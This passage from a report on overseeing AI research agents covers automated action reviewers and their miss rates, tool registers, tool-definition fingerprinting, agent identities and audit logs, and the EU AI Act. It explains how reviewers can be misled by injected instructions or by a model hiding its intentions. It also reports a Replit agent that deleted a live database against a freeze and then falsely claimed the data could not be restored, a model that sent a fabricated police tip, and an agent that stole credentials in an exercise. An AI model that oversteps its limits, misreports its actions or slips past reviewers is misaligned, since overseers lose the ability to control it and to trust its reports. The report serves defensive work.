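Auto mode did only slightly better than the list of tool names. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic built auto mode to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. Sharma and colleagues could also score it only on the calls that the agent agreed to make, which were a smaller set. CaMeL had low leakage, but it also refused 30 per cent of the calls that the tasks required.

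Auto mode allowed every unnecessary call that the researchers put in the user's message, because it is designed to treat the user's words as authorisation. Instructions that a user pastes from a stranger's email could therefore also count as permission, unless an absolute refusal applies.

A model can be a good judge of what a user asked for when the actions are short and plainly described. In Yan's study of everyday tasks, the participants were the weak point. They approved 46 per cent of the overreaching actions that the automated reviewer had correctly referred to them. Eighteen actions are too few to estimate an error rate, though.

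Research also involves harms that are harder to detect from a tool call. For example, an agent's web search for a freezer at 4,850 euros discloses confidential information if the price came from a confidential quote, but is harmless if it came from a public catalogue. Auto mode's classifier can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't receive the contents of the quotes. OpenAI's reviewer could in principle, but only if the harness sends it the search. Labels that record where data came from are a better control for this kind of leak.

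False claims are even harder for an action reviewer to catch. If a planted page gives the wrong energy figure, the email that repeats it still goes to the right colleague and contains the summary the analyst requested, so the classifier has no basis for blocking it. Someone has to check the claim against its sources separately, and the error rates for auto mode and Auto-review don't cover that check.

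### Choosing and testing a reviewer

A firm that builds its own research agent may also have to build its own reviewer. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight reviewer arrangements on 160 cases. Each operation appears both with and without valid authorisation, so a reviewer can't score well by blocking everything that looks risky. Two arrangements, one using Qwen3.5-27B and the other OpenAI's open safeguard model, judged every case correctly. Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations.

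On 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control systems, Qwen3.5-27B was correct 99.1 per cent of the time, but the safeguard model wrongly refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. Adding the safeguard as a second reviewer after Qwen caught Qwen's only wrong approval but also vetoed 171 permitted requests. Adding reviewers for safety could therefore make an agent much less useful for very little gain.

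An action can also be blocked because the reviewing software failed to give a decision. When Jing and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for a structured explanation, it gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. The harness blocked all of these, so the reviewer appeared strict when it had mostly failed to answer. Forcing the model to use a valid format fixed this, although some of its decisions were still wrong. Firms should count failed reviews separately from refusals, and test with authorised emails as well as forbidden ones.

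### The case for and against automated review

The case for automated review depends on comparing it with what people actually do. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers stopped only 13.6 per cent. Without automated review, many users would turn the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues add that an agent trained to complete a task has a reason to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle, whereas a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

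Willison accepts that automated review is better than asking tired people to approve commands, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about attackers than accidents, and doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise a normal-looking setup step that runs hostile software. He prefers not to give agents access to data or tools that could cause harm. An attacker can also practise against a reviewer that thousands of users share, and one successful attack may then work against many of those users.

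The developers' advice supports part of this objection. Anthropic writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. OpenAI found cases in which attackers could mislead Auto-review, and doesn't expect such systems to provide firm guarantees. It also warns that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

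Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users make similar exceptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a promotional article from Anthropic, describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who runs all his coding work in auto mode but switches back to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. An engineering manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people.

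An approval gate that misses 11 per cent of harmful calls is much better than one that misses 86 per cent, but neither guarantees that a harmful call will be blocked. In the earlier cost example, with a possible loss of $10,000 and one harmful call in a thousand, the human reviewer left an expected loss of $8.64 per call. A reviewer that missed 11 per cent would reduce that to $1.10. A fixed rule that made the harmful call impossible would reduce it to zero, no matter who was trying to cause the call.

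In the freezer run, the policy already blocks any email to the suppliers. Software can review the hundred or so searches, which nobody would read one by one, if it can identify which details came from the quotes. The analyst should still read the one email before it goes to Kim, including the energy figures that the software had no basis for flagging.

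## Tool registers, audit logs and legal duties in an organisation

The freezer policy expires with the run, but the firm keeps its tools, accounts and records for years. Administrators leave, software companies change their products, and eventually nobody remembers why the agents may contact a certain server. A firm that uses agents regularly therefore needs a register of tools, a separate identity for each agent, and a log that someone who was not involved in the run can understand.

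### A register of approved tools

A tool register names, for each tool, the person who answers for it, the data it may receive and the date of its next review. Suppose the firm also gives the freezer agent a delivery-cost calculator, a remote MCP tool that a freight company operates. Part of the register might look like this:

| Tool | Owner | Where it runs | Data it may receive | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
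| read_file | Finance manager | The firm's file server | Requests for files in the quotes folder | March 2027 |
| send_email | Head of IT | The firm's mail server | Text that a person has approved | March 2027 |
| delivery_cost | Purchasing manager | The freight company's server | Postcode, weight and dimensions | January 2027 |

The owner should be someone who knows why the firm needs the tool and has the authority to remove it. If a review is overdue, the harness should suspend the tool; otherwise nobody has much reason to do the review.

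Each entry in the tool register needs the server's address as well as the tool's name. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, states that names are unique only within one server, so two connected services can both offer a tool called "search".

Registering a tool doesn't give an agent permission to use it. Jin and colleagues separate registration, which makes a tool visible to the model, from authorisation, which determines whether each call is allowed. A calculator can be in a firm's register and still be missing from the policy for a particular run.

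### Agent identity and revocation

If an agent uses the analyst's account, the file server records only that the account opened a quote. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that such a record can't show whether the employee acted, the agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task. NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. The file server would then record "freezer agent, for the analyst".

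A separate identity also lets the firm cut off the agent without locking out the analyst. One command should stop the run, revoke its tokens and cancel any unused approvals. Revocation may not take effect everywhere at once, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. Short token lifetimes limit this delay. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests SCIM, an existing standard for managing accounts across many systems, as a possible way to revoke an agent's identities.

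Revoking access doesn't remove what the agent has stored. Anthropic warns that an injection saved in an agent's memory or working files loads again each time the agent starts. The firm should therefore inspect or delete those files before it gives the agent new credentials.

### Why approving a tool once is not enough

An administrator can read the code of a locally installed tool and pin its version, so that it stays the same until someone updates it. The firm cannot do this for a remote tool, which its operator can change at any time after the firm approves it.

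MCP gives only partial warning of such changes. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that servers notify subscribed clients when their list of tools changes. The freight company could also start storing everything it receives without changing its list of tools.

The harness can detect some changes itself. When the owner approves the calculator, the harness computes a fingerprint of its definition:

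h = H(server address, name, description, input fields, output fields, annotations)

It computes h again whenever it loads the tool. If the result differs, it suspends the tool and shows the owner the old and new definitions. Suppose the calculator required a postcode, weight and dimensions, and a new version adds a field for "competing offers". The model would probably fill in that field, because it has just read the quotes. The request for renewed approval should go to the purchasing manager, not to an analyst who is waiting for a delivery price.

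Annotations are the operator's own labels that describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a new "read-only" label is no reason to relax a rule.

A trial with fake data can sometimes reveal a change in how the server behaves, which a fingerprint can't detect. Anthropic recommends such trials for tools outside its reviewed directory. The firm could create quotes from invented suppliers, each with an unusual price, and look for those prices in outgoing requests. Anthropic used a similar marker after the internal exercise in which a pasted prompt led Claude to steal cloud credentials. Staff were discussing the prompt on Slack, which some of the company's agents read, so they added a distinctive string to the thread to reveal whether an agent had picked it up.

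A trial that finds no problems shows only how the tool behaved that day, so the firm should repeat it after each known change and at each review. It is also weak evidence of what content the tool will return later. An audited file connector can still return a supplier's quote that contains a hidden instruction, so the harness should screen the connector's results as carefully as it screens web pages.

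### What a useful log entry contains

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, erased the live database of the company SaaStr despite repeated instructions to freeze all changes. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* recounts that the agent then wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. The lecture concludes that an agent's report is not evidence, and that the system should check each effect against the outside world.

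Here is what the firm's log might contain for one call to the calculator:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | Freezer agent, run 412, for the analyst |
| Call and arguments | delivery_cost, with the postcode, the weight and "competing offers: Supplier 2, 4,850 euros" |
| Permission | A rule allowing delivery_cost, which the purchasing manager added on 3 November |
| Tool definition | A copy of the version in use at the time |
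| Sources read before the call | Three quotes and 41 web pages, with a stored copy of each |
| Confirmed effect | The firm's network gateway recorded a request to the freight company at 10:42 |

If a person had approved the call, the entry would name that person and include what the screen showed.

The log must also be complete. Jin and colleagues require three events for every executed call, in this order:

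permission decision → start → completion or failure

If the log records the start of a call but no earlier decision, either the call bypassed the gate or the log is faulty. The log should also record refused calls, because repeated attempts to email a supplier are a warning even if none succeeds.

The agent must not be able to edit these records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, recommends relying on the log of the system that receives a request, because the agent doesn't write that log. Firms also need to keep logs for months, because incidents can go undetected that long. In one case the article describes, an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the incident went undetected for 72 days.

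Isolating an agent can leave a gap in the records, as when Claude Cowork's virtual machine blocked customers' security monitoring. Anthropic advises other developers to discuss this problem with security teams early. Before buying such a product, a firm should find out which events the product can export and how quickly.

The log itself will contain confidential prices, so the firm should restrict access to it as strictly as to the quotes.

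### Tracing a leaked quote

Suppose Supplier 2 complains in January that a rival knows its price of 4,850 euros. The firm had allowed the calculator without limiting its fields, and it had not yet started checking for changed definitions. An investigator could proceed as follows:

1. **Find who opened the quote.** The file server's log lists the analyst and the freezer agent separately.
2. **List what left the firm afterwards.** The agent's log contains 38 searches, 60 page requests, one call to the calculator and one email.
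3. **Look for the price.** It appears in the email to Kim, as intended, and in the call to the calculator. The investigator also reads the searches for rephrased versions, such as "a third below list".
4. **Find what allowed the call.** The rule permitted any use of delivery_cost.
5. **Find what may have prompted it.** The stored definition includes the new field for competing offers, which was absent on 3 November. None of the pages or quotes asks for this information.
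6. **Confirm the transfer.** The gateway recorded the request, and the investigator asks the freight company for its own log.

This is strong evidence that the new field prompted the disclosure, but the order of events doesn't prove it. The investigator can rerun the task several times with fake quotes, using the old definition in some runs and the new one in others. If the agent sends prices only with the new definition, the explanation becomes much more convincing.

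The firm can't tell from the log whether the freight company passed the price to the rival. The analyst might have mentioned it by phone. But the firm already knows enough to suspend the calculator for every agent, search other runs for the same disclosure and tell Supplier 2 what happened.

### MCP, OWASP and NIST

The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show a tool's inputs before sending them and log its use. The specification marks these points as "should", not "must", and the protocol doesn't prescribe any form of user interaction, so a buyer can't infer from "supports MCP" that a product will ask for approval. An earlier revision, from Model Context Protocol (2025), lists explicit user consent to data access among its key principles.

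MCP also lets a server request information from the user during a task. NIST warns that an agent could use this feature to obtain passwords, although the protocol's guidance is against using it for sensitive information. A request from the calculator for the analyst's password might look like an ordinary part of the run.

In December 2025, OWASP, a software security non-profit, published a list of ten risks for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025). Five are directly relevant to the freezer run. The descriptions below follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*.

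| OWASP risk | In the freezer run | A relevant control |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, goal hijack | A hidden instruction redirects the research | Separation of reading from acting |
| ASI02, tool misuse | The agent emails quotes to a supplier | Rules on recipients |
| ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses the analyst's login to open payroll | A separate identity with narrow rights |
| ASI04, supply chain | The calculator's definition changes | The register and renewed approval |
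| ASI09, exploitation of human trust | A false explanation persuades the analyst to approve an email | A request that shows the actual call |

NIST is still developing its guidance. In its February draft on agent identity, it asks how to make logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. In October, Booth (2026) presented ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they include temporary and revocable access, human involvement when the stakes rise, and a record that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and it hasn't yet published its practical guide. It is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls for single-agent and multi-agent systems.

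NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents on 16 October, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their definition of a "control incident" covers only significant actions that nobody instructed, and that an attacker's injection counts as an instruction. If the freezer agent emails quotes to the third supplier without being told to, this could be a control incident, but not if a hidden instruction prompted the email. The firm can't tell which happened unless its log includes what the agent had read.

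### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July and postponed this requirement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts.

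Whether a research agent counts as high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose, not on how autonomous it is:

| Research task | Likely high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare laboratory freezers | No | Annex III doesn't list equipment purchases |
| Summarise scientific papers for a laboratory | No | Annex III doesn't list general literature reviews |
| Research job applicants and rank them | Yes | Annex III lists recruitment |
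| Assess whether a person can repay a loan | Yes | Annex III lists the creditworthiness of individuals |
| Assess a supplier's finances | No | The credit entry doesn't cover companies |
| Research facts and law for a judge | Yes | Annex III lists this use by courts |

Article 6 exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a preparatory task. An agent that only indexes documents for a court might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, so it would not cover the agent that ranks applicants.

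A firm can also take on heavier legal duties by changing an agent's purpose. If it uses a general research agent to select job applicants, Article 25 of the EU AI Act may treat the firm as the system's provider. The Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

### Who answers for an approval

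A required approval can shift blame onto the person who gave it. Suppose the harness had asked the analyst "Allow delivery_cost?" without showing the arguments, and the analyst had agreed. The log would record the analyst as the approver, although the freight company changed the tool, the purchasing manager allowed it without limits and somebody else designed the prompt. NIST warns that when people approve requests reflexively, human review undermines the accountability it was supposed to provide.

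However, holding reviewers responsible for some decisions gives them more reason to read carefully. If the screen shows the full address and the analyst still sends the quotes to the wrong Kim, the mistake is the analyst's.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Act mentions this danger particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as research agents do. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

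The law treats over-reliance as a foreseeable problem, so a company would have difficulty arguing that a click on an uninformative prompt was effective oversight. This is an interpretation of the text, and courts haven't tested it because the duties don't yet apply. Contracts and national law, not the Act, determine whether the company or its employee must compensate Supplier 2.

The wording on automation bias is rather weak, however, because it concerns people's awareness of the bias, not how many harmful requests they catch. A provider might try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual, but neither Anthropic's experiment on approvals nor Yan's tested whether such a warning helps. A firm would learn more by testing reviewers with planted requests, as Anthropic did.

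The freezer comparison isn't high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it, but the firm can still assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. The purchasing manager can be responsible for the calculator, and the head of IT for what the approval screen shows. The log should record how many requests the analyst received that day. If the analyst had to review 60, the manager who assigned that workload should answer for it.
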